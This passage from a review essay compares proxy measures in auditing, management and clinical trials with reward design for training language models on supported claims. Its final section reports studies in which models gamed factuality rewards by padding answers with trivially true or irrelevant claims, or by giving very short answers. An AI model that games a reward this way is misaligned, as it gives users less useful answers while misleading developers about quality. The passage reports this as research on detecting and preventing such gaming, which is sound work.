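Van Rinsum and colleagues also review experiments in which auditors did better with an aid. In one, auditors who used a questionnaire about a company's internal controls found more weaknesses than those without it. In another, an aid made auditors consider the harm a favourable opinion could cause, and they became more willing to insist that a client reduce the stated value of obsolete stock.

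A checklist helps auditors find weaknesses because each item directs them to a place to look. To assess fraud risk, they must also weigh the signs against each other, which a plain list doesn't help them do. In a 1997 experiment by Eining and colleagues, auditors with a checklist were no better at assessing the probability of fraud than auditors without one. A more advanced computer aid did help auditors distinguish fraud from honest accounts. Wood suggests either calculating the risk mechanically from the red flags or having a less senior auditor complete the list and a manager make the judgement. The second proposal resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

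A checklist may also contain the wrong items, a problem that completing it more carefully would not solve. According to NC State's *Study IDs Best 'Red Flags' Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud*, the benchmarks auditors most often use to identify fraud risk are less effective than some they use less often. Moyes cites a 1986 study in which audit partners considered only a third of the red flags significant predictors of fraud. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, recommends that firms consider adapting their internal-control questionnaires to each client, as Murthy and Wheeler (2017) note in *The Effects of Decision-Aid Design on Auditor Performance*.

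Auditors seem to do better when an aid follows the way fraud happens. In *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks when a prompt made them connect the red flags with what managers were trying to achieve. Bierstaker, Hanes Downey and colleagues (2022), in *Fraud Risk Assessment*, describe experiments that replaced the checklist with a one-page story about a real fraud. *Effects of Stories and Checklist Decision Aids on Knowledge Structure Development* reports that auditors who read stories made judgements closer to those of experts than checklist users did. One Big Four firm changed its fraud training as a result. A story connects a manager's motive with the method and the traces it leaves in the accounts, which a checklist presents as separate items. But agreement with experts is a proxy for catching fraud, and these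 experiments do not show that the readers would catch more of it.

### Verifying estimates piece by piece

Some of the most important figures in a company's accounts are forecasts. The value of a patent, for example, depends on future sales and costs, and on the rate at which the company discounts later income. An auditor can test the managers' calculation or take another approach, such as making an independent estimate.

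Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about how they audit complex estimates. The auditors overwhelmingly chose to test the managers' calculation, and they verified its elements one at a time instead of analysing the estimate as a whole. For example, a retailer might value a chain of shops by assuming that sales will grow by 8% a year. An auditor can trace the 8% to an approved budget, ask a specialist to confirm the discount rate and recalculate the total. Every step may succeed even if another document in the same office contains a plan to close a third of the shops.

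The auditors described failures of this kind, including missing conflicts between an estimate and the company's other data or outside conditions, and relying too heavily on specialists to identify and challenge the critical assumptions. Griffith and colleagues argue that piecemeal verification works for accounts with little uncertainty and that firms extended it to estimates, where it works less well. They don't attribute the failures to laziness. Auditing standards and firms' own policies emphasised verifying the managers' model, and inspectors' methods reinforced this habit. The division of knowledge between auditors and specialists also made it harder for anyone to judge the estimate as a whole.

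These interviews are the auditing evidence that most resembles an AI answer in which every claim has a source but the conclusion is poor. Nobody games the check, and each verification may be correct. But interviews cannot show how often the approach lets a bad estimate through, or how much of the problem would remain if inspectors worked differently.

A related experiment suggests that the habit can change. In *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015) encouraged auditors to adopt a deliberative mindset, which means weighing a question with an open mind before settling it. This made them better at identifying unreasonable estimates, so at least some must have already had the necessary knowledge but not been using it.

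US regulators revised their standard on estimates in 2018 to emphasise scepticism and possible bias among managers. Auditors must now consider evidence that contradicts an estimate as well as evidence that supports it, as the accounting firm KPM explains. In Britain, inspectors in 2022 still found fault with the work on estimates at four of the seven largest firms, according to Inflo's *Auditing Accounting Estimates FRC Audit Inspections 2022* (2022). CAQ's *The Role of the Auditor* (2024), from a US industry body, urges auditors to keep a "fraud lens" throughout the audit and to help junior staff feel able to raise concerns. These habits are difficult to document, and a firm could easily reduce the advice to another item on a checklist.

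### Power's audit society

The British accounting scholar Michael Power extended the argument from auditors to the organisations they examine. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he observed that audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools, universities and much else. Outside auditors can seldom judge medicine or teaching directly, so they examine the organisation's own systems for controlling quality, and the organisation must produce records, procedures and targets for them to check. Power argues that organisations reshape themselves to be auditable, and that an audit can reassure people without establishing whether the work is good.

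He described two ways this can go wrong. In decoupling, a separate set of records satisfies the auditors while the real work continues much as before. In colonisation, the demands of auditing change the work itself, and staff put more effort into whatever leaves a record. The surgical checklists in Houston, complete on paper but barely performed, are an example of decoupling. The auditors Griffith and colleagues interviewed are closer to colonisation, because inspection had affected how they worked.

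Power built his case mainly from history, policy documents and interpretation, and did not estimate how often either outcome occurs. The thesis is also hard to test because the two outcomes are nearly opposite, so a critic can call the result decoupling if the work hasn't changed and colonisation if it has.

For a fair test of Power's thesis, researchers would have to state the expected outcome in advance. They could compare similar organisations before and after outside audits begin, using measures of quality that the auditors never see. Evidence that unrecorded work kept its share of staff time, or that independently measured quality improved along with the records, would count against the thesis. The comparison of English and Scottish hospitals already counts against its broadest version, because it found no sign of neglect in less closely monitored care.

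### Surrogation in the laboratory

Colonisation can occur while staff still know that the records are not the work, whereas surrogation means people lose sight of that difference. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* gives the example of a car company that wants to be innovative and measures this by counting the new features on each model. Managers may come to treat adding features as innovation and overlook other ways to innovate.

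*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) introduced the term "surrogation" for managers acting as though a measure were the strategy it represents. The paper predicted this behavior from the psychology of attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing. For example, someone asked whether a car is innovative might instead judge how many new features it has. In two experiments, surrogation was more common when participants' pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several.

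Researchers look for surrogation in decisions because the definition concerns how people act. Pay makes those decisions hard to interpret. A manager who earns a bonus for each new feature may add features while knowing that they do little for innovation. Adding a second measure to the bonus would change that manager's choices without changing their beliefs.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found less surrogation among people who had helped choose the strategy. This is harder to explain by pay alone, because helping to choose a strategy does not in itself change what a manager earns from each measure. It probably worked by keeping the measure's purpose in managers' minds.

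*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* used brain scans to compare how people process phrases about measures and phrases about strategies. Regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were more active for the measures. Measures may therefore be easier to think about than the strategies behind them, which would help explain why people substitute measures for strategies. However, a difference in brain activity does not show that anyone has confused the two.

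Some recorded care fell after the government stopped paying British family doctors for it, but this does not settle whether surrogation had occurred. The doctors may never have confused the indicators with good care, or payment may have sustained a confusion that faded once the money stopped. To find out which, researchers would have to ask doctors, before and after the payments ended, to judge the quality of care in cases where their answers had no consequences.

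*When Performance Goals Backfire* (Government Executive, 2019) summarises the advice for managers that Tayler and a colleague, Harris, drew from the research. They recommend involving staff in developing a strategy, because telling people about it is not enough. In hospitals, they found that doctors who had helped set the objectives could often choose the right course despite a particular measure. They also recommend loosening the link between measures and pay. This should help whether managers have confused the measure with the goal or are knowingly pursuing the bonus, so an employer can try it without knowing which is happening.

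## Clinical trials and the ranking of medical evidence

Critics of medical research often merge two complaints. The first is that researchers study treatments that suit a randomised trial and neglect the rest, because medicine ranks such trials highest. The second is that trials measure whatever changes quickly, such as a laboratory reading, instead of whether patients live longer or feel better. The two complaints need separate evidence, because a panel of doctors can rank trials highest and still distrust one that measured the wrong outcome.

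### What a hierarchy ranks

Many panels that write treatment guidelines use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how certain they are about a treatment's effect, as high, moderate, low or very low. Each rating covers one outcome, so the same drug can have high-certainty evidence on deaths and low-certainty evidence on pain. In the simplified version that GRADE's developers published in 2025, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from other studies of treatments starts at low, as *Core GRADE 4* explains. Panels then lower the rating for faults, such as signs that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished, and occasionally raise it.

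One of these faults is indirectness, a mismatch between the panel's question and the available studies. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes how the mismatch can be in the patients, treatment, comparison or outcome. Differences between patients seldom matter much, because a treatment's relative effect is usually similar across groups. Measuring a surrogate endpoint instead of an outcome patients care about matters more, because treatments that improve surrogates have often disappointed when trials measured the outcome itself.

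Panels therefore lower the rating by one or two levels for a surrogate, depending on how likely they think it is that changing the surrogate will change the real outcome. Kidney failure, for example, disturbs the body's calcium and phosphate, which can lead to broken bones and heart attacks. If a trial measures only calcium and phosphate, Guyatt and colleagues would take off two levels. If it measures bone density, which is closer to fractures, they might take off one. A randomised trial that loses two levels ends up rated low, which is where a non-randomised study starts.

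A rating lowered because the evidence is indirect can be lowered further for other reasons. Six randomised trials with 458 patients compared two ways of widening a narrowed heart valve. None measured patients' symptoms over the long term, so reviewers had to infer them from the size of the valve opening. They gave the evidence on symptoms a very low rating because it was indirect and the results were imprecise and inconsistent.

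GRADE discourages the use of surrogate endpoints, the practice in the second complaint, because it can rate evidence based on them up to two levels lower. Anyone who blames the ranking of evidence for surrogate endpoints has to explain why researchers keep using them despite the lower rating.

### Questions that suit trials

Guyatt and colleagues, who defend GRADE, acknowledge that guideline panels sometimes overlook useful evidence because no trial closely matches their question. For example, a panel considering a treatment for children may look only for trials in children and conclude that no evidence exists, even though trials in adults would help. These panels are misapplying GRADE, which allows even clinical experience to count as very low-certainty evidence.

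*Evidence based medicine* (Greenhalgh, Howick and Maskrey, 2014) gives several examples of guidelines that fit patients poorly, and the strongest is the patient with several diseases. Guidelines usually cover one condition at a time, and treating one condition can make another worse. An audit of one day's emergency admissions at one hospital counted 18 patients with 44 diagnoses. The national guidelines relevant to their immediate care ran to 3,679 pages, or about 122 hours of reading. The paper also describes doctors who follow a computer template for a diabetes check-up and fail to act on a serious unrelated symptom that the patient mentions in passing. This failure is neglect, because the doctor has done the diabetes check properly.

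These examples make the first complaint plausible but don't show how much research the hierarchy has displaced. Greenhalgh and colleagues also point to another cause, saying that drug and device companies increasingly set the research agenda. Even if nobody ranked evidence, a company would rather test a pill than a better way of talking to patients, because it can sell the pill. Public funders have nothing to sell, so researchers could separate the two causes by comparing what these funders supported before and after they adopted evidence rankings.

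Relying on judgement has drawbacks too. Surgeons sometimes wash out a painful knee joint, although the benefit is unproven unless the joint contains a loose fragment. The rate of this operation in England ranges from 3 to 48 per 100,000 people, and differences in patients' needs are unlikely to explain that range. Greenhalgh and colleagues credit guidelines based on trials and other studies with reducing deaths from asthma and from blood clots after surgery.

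### Why trials use quick outcomes

Trials use surrogates mainly to save time and money. Patient Care Online gives the example of breast cancer that has spread. Women diagnosed in 1991 typically lived about 14.5 months, those diagnosed in 2001 about 22 months, and later patients about 26. Survival is the outcome that matters most, but as better treatment lengthens it, a trial needs many more patients to detect the same three-month improvement and may have to follow them for several more years.

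Cancer researchers often use progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies. Suppose a new drug lengthens this time from 4 months to 8, and patients in both groups then live another 16 months. Progression-free survival doubles, but total survival rises by only a fifth, from 20 months to 24. The same four-month gain is much easier to detect in progression-free survival. The difference in total survival may shrink if patients on the old treatment switch to the new drug once their tumours grow.

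Two cancer specialists, Christopher Booth and Elizabeth Eisenhauer, challenged this reasoning in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* in April 2012. They questioned whether progression-free survival was meaningful or merely measurable, and used paclitaxel in ovarian cancer to argue that switching need not hide a survival benefit. HemOnc Today's *Quest for clinically meaningful PFS benefit an ‘imperfect science’* (2014) reported that specialists were still asking what the measure was worth to patients. In a November 2023 article, Booth and other colleagues argued that drug companies should not use progression-free survival as the primary endpoint when seeking approval. Targeted Therapies in Oncology's *Should Progression-Free Survival Be the Primary End Point* (2024) discusses that article.

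A delay in tumour growth may be worthwhile in itself if it spares the patient pain or harsher treatment. However, a scan of the tumour cannot confirm this benefit because it does not measure how patients feel.

### When a surrogate works

*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) is a report for an American institute that assesses the value of drugs. Its main requirement for a surrogate is that the treatment affects the outcome through it, so that changing the surrogate changes the outcome. Correlation between the two is not enough.

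Suppose 10% of patients with an abnormal blood reading die within a year, compared with 5% of those with a normal one, and a drug makes everyone's reading normal. If the abnormality causes the extra deaths, the death rate among patients who had abnormal readings should fall from 10% to about 5%. If an underlying disease causes both the reading and the deaths, the rate will stay at 10%. If, in that second case, the drug also has a side effect that kills a further 4% of patients, the rate will rise to 14%. The blood test shows normal readings in all three cases, so making it more accurate would not help distinguish them.

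Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, proved to be a reliable surrogate. The virus destroys the immune cells that protect patients from fatal infections, and the drugs work by stopping it from copying itself, so a fall in viral load is a step towards better health. Greenhalgh and colleagues count combination treatment for HIV among the large early gains, which they contrast with the marginal ones medicine now pursues. The link between LDL cholesterol and heart disease is also strong enough for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to accept a fall in LDL as grounds for regular approval of a drug.

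Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that even a good surrogate predicts only the benefit. A drug that lowers cholesterol can still harm the liver, so researchers have to look for harm separately.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra heartbeats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers, and these survivors have a higher risk of sudden death. Drugs could suppress the beats, so it was reasonable to hope they would also prevent the deaths. According to Wiki Journal Club, studies in the 1970s and 1980s were too small to show whether they did, and the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for a much larger trial.

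Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres, according to the trial record at Veeva, a clinical research software and data company. Doctors first tried up to three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) on each patient and checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. By the end of March 1989, they had recruited 2,309 patients and suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 (75%), according to *Preliminary report* (1989). Only these 1,727 went on to the main comparison, in which they were randomly assigned to continue with the drug or take a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which they had.

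In April 1989 the board monitoring the trial's safety found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs. Their final report in 1991 covered 1,498 patients, followed for an average of ten months. Journal Watch (1991) summarised the totals, which break down as follows:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
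|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Most of the extra deaths came from abnormal heart rhythms, the danger that the drugs were supposed to reduce. Non-fatal problems such as fainting were equally common in both groups, so a trial that counted only those would have missed the harm as well. The researchers could not explain how the drugs caused the deaths.

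The researchers continued to test moricizine in a second stage, changing the entry rules to enrol patients at greater risk of serious rhythm problems. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they stopped this stage early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it. The drug was also unlikely to prolong life after that period.

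The trial is unusually strong evidence against a surrogate because of how it selected patients. The drug had already suppressed the extra beats in everyone who entered the comparison, so a failure to suppress them could not explain the deaths. No one had gamed the measure either, since the heart recordings were genuine. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this was a causal failure, because the beats and the deaths were correlated in untreated patients, but the drugs changed the beats without preventing the deaths. Suppressing the beats by some safer means might still have helped, since the trial tested particular drugs in patients with few or no symptoms.

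A developer could test a checkability reward in much the same way, by comparing answers from models whose scores had already risen in training with answers from untrained versions, on an outcome that the training did not reward.

### Accelerated approval

The FDA created its accelerated approval programme in 1992 to get HIV drugs to patients sooner. A company can sell a drug for a serious condition once the drug has improved a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then verify that benefit in a confirmatory trial. According to Fortune (2024), 85% of accelerated approvals now go to cancer drugs.

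*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed the 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 20 (43%) had improved survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials. Another 19 had shown no such improvement, and results for the other 7 were not yet available. Yet the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, and 10 (22%) had been withdrawn. At least nine uses therefore gained regular approval without evidence that patients lived longer or better.

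A wider group of approvals from 2013 to 2023 shows how this happened. *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a press release from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), reports the evidence behind 48 conversions to regular approval. Overall survival supported 40% of them and progression-free survival 44%. Most of the rest relied on how many patients' tumours shrank, sometimes along with how long the shrinkage lasted. Many of the trials meant to verify a surrogate therefore measured another surrogate.

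Some newspapers reported the results as proof that many cancer drugs do not work. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* correctly objected that a trial can miss a real survival benefit. This is more likely when the trial is small or patients switch treatments. But Liu and colleagues' figures show that the FDA often stopped requiring proof before anyone had produced it.

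Later research gives a mixed picture. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* counted 166 accelerated approvals for cancer from 1992 to 2022, of which 102 had become regular approvals by August 2024 and 30 had been withdrawn. Drugs that improved survival did convert faster, in a median of 2.15 years compared with 3.70 for those that did not. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* examined 178,708 patients who received such drugs early through Medicare, the US government's insurance scheme mainly for older people. About 80% took them for uses that later gained regular approval. About 17% took them for uses that companies or the FDA later withdrew, and by 2020 that share had reached about a quarter. Liu and colleagues found that regular approval is itself an uncertain sign of benefit, so the 80% may overstate how many patients benefited.

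*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal et al., 2026) found that most of the drugs it studied had better results in ordinary practice than existing treatments. Most of the researchers work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs. Doctors chose who received each treatment instead of assigning patients at random, so healthier patients may have been more likely to get the new drugs. Evidence hierarchies rank such comparisons below randomised trials because of this risk.

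### Drugs that failed confirmation

Later trials can correct a decision based on a surrogate measure, as they did with Genentech's drug Avastin. The FDA gave it accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008, after it had delayed tumour growth without lengthening life. Four confirmatory trials then found no benefit on either measure, and the FDA withdrew approval for that use in 2011 despite the company's appeal. Kaltenboeck and colleagues link the lack of a survival benefit to deaths caused by the treatment, a harm that tumour scans could not reveal.

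In other cases the FDA accepted a weak result on the surrogate itself. Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a fatal muscle-wasting disease in which boys lack the protein dystrophin. Senior FDA staff thought a drug would need to restore dystrophin to at least 10% of the normal level to be reasonably likely to help. In 2016 the agency approved Exondys 51, which had produced less than 1% of the normal level and had not improved how far patients could walk in six minutes. The drug's maker, Sarepta, missed the deadline for the confirmatory results and kept selling the drug.

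A later Sarepta treatment, the gene therapy Elevidys, did go through a confirmatory trial. Treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 points for boys on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. The FDA converted its accelerated approval to regular approval for boys who could still walk, partly because families valued gains on secondary measures such as the time taken to stand up. Families reasonably argued that the main scale might miss what mattered to them, but the trial was not designed to support conclusions from the secondary measures. Several patients later died of acute liver failure.

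### Changes to the rules

Congress tightened the programme in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and can withdraw a failed drug more quickly. Companies must report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. The FDA's draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (January 2025), sets out when a trial counts as under way. Kaltenboeck and colleagues list the three tests: the trial must have a realistic completion date, show progress towards it and have begun enrolling patients.

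An early start matters because patients are less willing to join a trial, and risk getting a placebo, once they can get the drug from their doctor. The new withdrawal powers also seem to have helped. Under the old rules, contested withdrawals took 11 months for Avastin and 30 for Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. The first contested withdrawal under the new rules, for the cancer drug Pepaxto, took seven months. The FDA has withdrawn 25 cancer approvals since 2021, usually by asking the company to act, compared with six between 1999 and 2021. Some of the increase came before the law changed.

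These reforms do not cover most cancer drugs approved on surrogates. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study published in July 2026. The study found that, over two decades, most US approvals of cancer drugs for adults were regular approvals for additional uses, based on surrogates. Elbaz et al. point out that regular approval normally carries no duty to confirm the benefit afterwards. Accelerated approval attracts more criticism, but it requires companies to study whether the drug improves the real outcome.

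### The dispute over evidence-based medicine

The evidence-based medicine movement popularised evidence hierarchies in the 1990s. David Sackett, one of its founders, wrote in 1996 that research can inform a doctor's expertise but never replace it. First10EM, an emergency doctor's website, quotes this passage in the movement's defence. Critics reply that practice has drifted from this principle. Rees argues in *Why we should let “evidence-based medicine” rest in peace* that doctors have come to treat randomised trials as the standard of truth, and that tying guidelines closely to them has led to error.

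Greenhalgh and colleagues support the movement's aims but say that companies have learned to exploit its mark of quality. Companies can choose a surrogate outcome that flatters their drug, set the rival drug's dose too high or too low, or publish selectively. In one review of industry trials of antidepressants, companies had published 37 of the 38 trials with positive findings but only 14 of the 36 with negative ones. Positive trials therefore made up 73% of the published trials but 51% of all those in the review. Selective publication is gaming, and checking each published trial more strictly would not reveal the unpublished ones.

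The best-known application of the McNamara fallacy to medicine, O'Mahony (2017), uses hospital death statistics, National Health Service targets and quality assurance as examples. These are ways of managing hospitals, and we can learn little from evidence on them about whether trials use poor endpoints, so the paper bears less on trials than critics sometimes assume.

Defenders of strict evidence can point to the arrhythmia trial. Doctors had a plausible theory and a measure that responded to treatment, but a randomised trial that counted deaths showed that the treatment was killing people. The trial exposed the bad measure because it was randomised and tracked the outcome that mattered. A randomised trial that measured only heartbeats would have made the drugs look successful. A comparison of deaths without randomisation would have been hard to interpret, because doctors might have given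 the drugs to the patients they were most worried about.

But someone has to pay for such a trial. The arrhythmia trial received public money, whereas a company that can already sell its drug has little reason to hurry. In 2022 government inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. The economic models would predict this delay, since companies win approval by showing an effect on the surrogate and have to pay for measuring anything else.

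Counting deaths in trials also doesn't help with questions that trials never test, or when a doctor follows the guideline and ignores the patient. For the second problem, Greenhalgh and colleagues endorse judging doctors by the share of eligible patients who took part in deciding whether to take a statin, a common cholesterol-lowering drug, instead of the share who were prescribed one. The economic models support adding a measure of neglected work like this. Patients would need to report whether they took part, because a doctor could tick a box for a shared decision as easily as the surgical teams in Houston ticked theirs.

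## Training AI to make supported claims and legible answers

Several teams have rewarded models for supported claims and then measured qualities they had not rewarded, much as the arrhythmia trial counted deaths after the drugs had suppressed the extra beats. Most of the trained models made fewer false claims. Many also gave answers that were less useful, though changes to the reward could often prevent this.

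### Rewarding supported claims

Chen and colleagues, who devised the F/(T+1) reward, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small, openly available model from Meta. They checked its answers with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and searches for evidence on each. This normally takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training, so they ran the steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

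Their full reward has three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · R

T is the number of claims and F is the number that have support, so the first term rewards precision, the share of claims with support. The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each extra claim add less than the one before. R is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

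Chen and colleagues trained separate models with different reward terms and tested them on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. GPT-4o, a stronger model than the judge used for the reward, compared each answer with one from the original model. A win rate of 50% means that training made the answers neither better nor worse overall.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
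|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone made the answers more accurate and more detailed, yet GPT-4o preferred them only 43.5% of the time. Adding a small bonus for detail improved accuracy and detail again, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. When the researchers read the answers, they found more statements that were true but general and irrelevant. The early answer about Leon Wildes, with its many facts about immigration law, is an extreme case. A stricter fact-checker would also accept such statements, so the problem is that the reward doesn't measure relevance.

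Replacing the detail bonus with the relevance judgement raised the win rate to 54.4%, and precision was only 1.6 points lower than with the reward for precision alone. The economic models predict this kind of improvement when someone starts to measure neglected work, and a judge not used in training detected it. The last two rows fit the prediction that a stronger reward does more harm. With ten times the weight on detail, the model made about a third more supported claims but lost to the original more often than it won.

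The effect of the small detail bonus is less certain. At λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. Chen and colleagues report a single figure for each reward, so part of the drop from 43.5% to 36.9% may be chance variation between training runs.

### Why the answers did not get shorter

When Chen and colleagues compared rewards, the model rewarded for precision alone made more supported claims than the original model, but its answers became less relevant. This result differs from their warning that a model rewarded for precision will learn to write short answers, because one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty.

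Answers did become less detailed in an earlier, supervised stage, in which the model learned to imitate selected examples. The researchers had the original model write ten answers to each question and kept the one with the highest precision. This favours short answers. If a model gets each claim right half the time, a three-claim answer has a 1 in 8 chance of being flawless, but a thirty-claim answer has about a 1 in a billion chance. This stage raised precision to 55.9% and reduced the number of supported claims to 17.5. Reinforcement learning then raised that number above its original level.

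The reward formula may explain part of the recovery, because the 1 in F/(T+1) penalises very short answers. An answer with one correct claim scores 1/2, while an answer with thirty correct claims scores 30/31. A reward of F/T would give both a perfect score, so it would not discourage the shorter answer.

### Padding a factuality score

The share of supported claims also rises when an answer includes statements that could hardly be false. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much such statements can raise scores on FActScore, an earlier checker that compares claims with Wikipedia. They trained one copy of a small model to write uninformative biographies and another to repeat easy facts. The ordinary model scored 54.0%, the uninformative one 83.0% and the repetitive one 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with uninformative text.

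Their remedy filters the claims before they reach the checker. The filter weights each claim by how much it adds to facts that are trivially true of any such subject, such as that the person exists. It then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim follows from another. With the filter, the uninformative model's score fell to 36.2%, the repetitive model's to 21.9% and GPT-2's to less than 1%, while the ordinary model still scored 49.6%.

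Ordinary answers seem to contain little of this padding. *DnDScore* (2024) used the same filter to remove repeated claims, and FActScore changed by no more than two percent for all but one method of splitting the text. A developer who tested the unfiltered score on ordinary answers would therefore notice little wrong with it until training pushed a model towards padding.

### All-or-nothing rewards

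Jiang and colleagues taught their models to pad their answers. A separate team, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), found in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* that a model can learn to pad from the reward alone. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score higher on VeriScore, the claim checker that Chen and colleagues had used. The share of false claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges open-ended replies, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The trained model added true but irrelevant claims and replaced details with broad, trivially true statements. Its results in mathematics and programming barely changed.

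The team's alternative reward is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the documents it retrieves, and 0 if it finds any. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, six of them true. Adding ten true claims about something else raises the share of true claims from 60% to 80%, but the all-or-nothing reward stays at 0 until the four false claims are gone. This reward reduced false claims further, to 37.5%, and left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged at 53.9. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

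A model can also earn an all-or-nothing reward by saying very little. Training normally includes a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened this penalty, the model gave very short, uninformative answers. The good result therefore depended on both the penalty and the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to hold unmeasured features constant works on the same principle.

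Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, reran both rewards on several small models, using a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. On Llama-3.1-8B the score rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. On Qwen3-8B it moved by less than half a point, and on the smaller Qwen3-4B it fell slightly. The benefit evidently depends on the model or on details of the training. The score does not measure relevance, so these reruns cannot show whether relevance suffered again. Luo and colleagues got higher scores, 71.8 on Llama-3.1-8B and 69.1 on Qwen3-8B, by training models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build the answer from the reliable steps.

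### Leaving facts out

A precise, relevant answer can still omit most of what the reader needs. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-14B for truthfulness, using a small model to estimate how truthful each claim was. On encyclopaedia-style questions, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but recall, a measure of how much the answers cover, fell from 0.661 to 0.369. On two other question sets, recall held steady, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 36.8% and 15.3% of the time. The reward also included a length penalty and a small term for general quality, so the truthfulness reward may not explain the whole change.

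To restore coverage, Li and colleagues gave the model a checklist of facts for each question. They had the original model answer eight times, checked its claims against Wikipedia, and kept the supported ones after removing duplicates and minor points. Rewarding only the checklist raised the win rates to 95.0% and 81.5%, but precision fell on all three sets of questions. The best mixture weighted truthfulness and the checklist equally. It raised precision to 0.552 and kept recall at 0.681 on the encyclopaedia-style questions, and the model trained with it won 94.6% and 65.5% of comparisons on the other two sets.

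One of their results seems to contradict Chen and colleagues. Adding a simple count of claims to a factuality reward raised the win rate from 29.6% to 70.3% on one set of questions and from 30.2% to 61.5% on another. The models' starting points may explain the difference, because extra detail may make a sparse answer more useful but a full one less useful. The claim-count experiment began with a version of the model whose answers covered much less than the original's, so extra claims could fill gaps. The model that Chen and colleagues rewarded for precision was already making more supported claims than the original, and its extra claims strayed from the question.

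Rewarding coverage can also make answers worse. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Eat Your Precision* that training a model on rubrics made its answers fuller, but added so much unnecessary or false content that they were less popular than the original model's.

### Answers with quotations that were still untrue

Before these experiments, DeepMind had tried having a model support its answers with verbatim quotations. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* describes GopherCite, a version of the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. When GopherCite writes a quotation, the software allows only text that appears word for word in a retrieved document, so the model cannot invent one. Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to support it, and DeepMind trained a reward model on their judgements.

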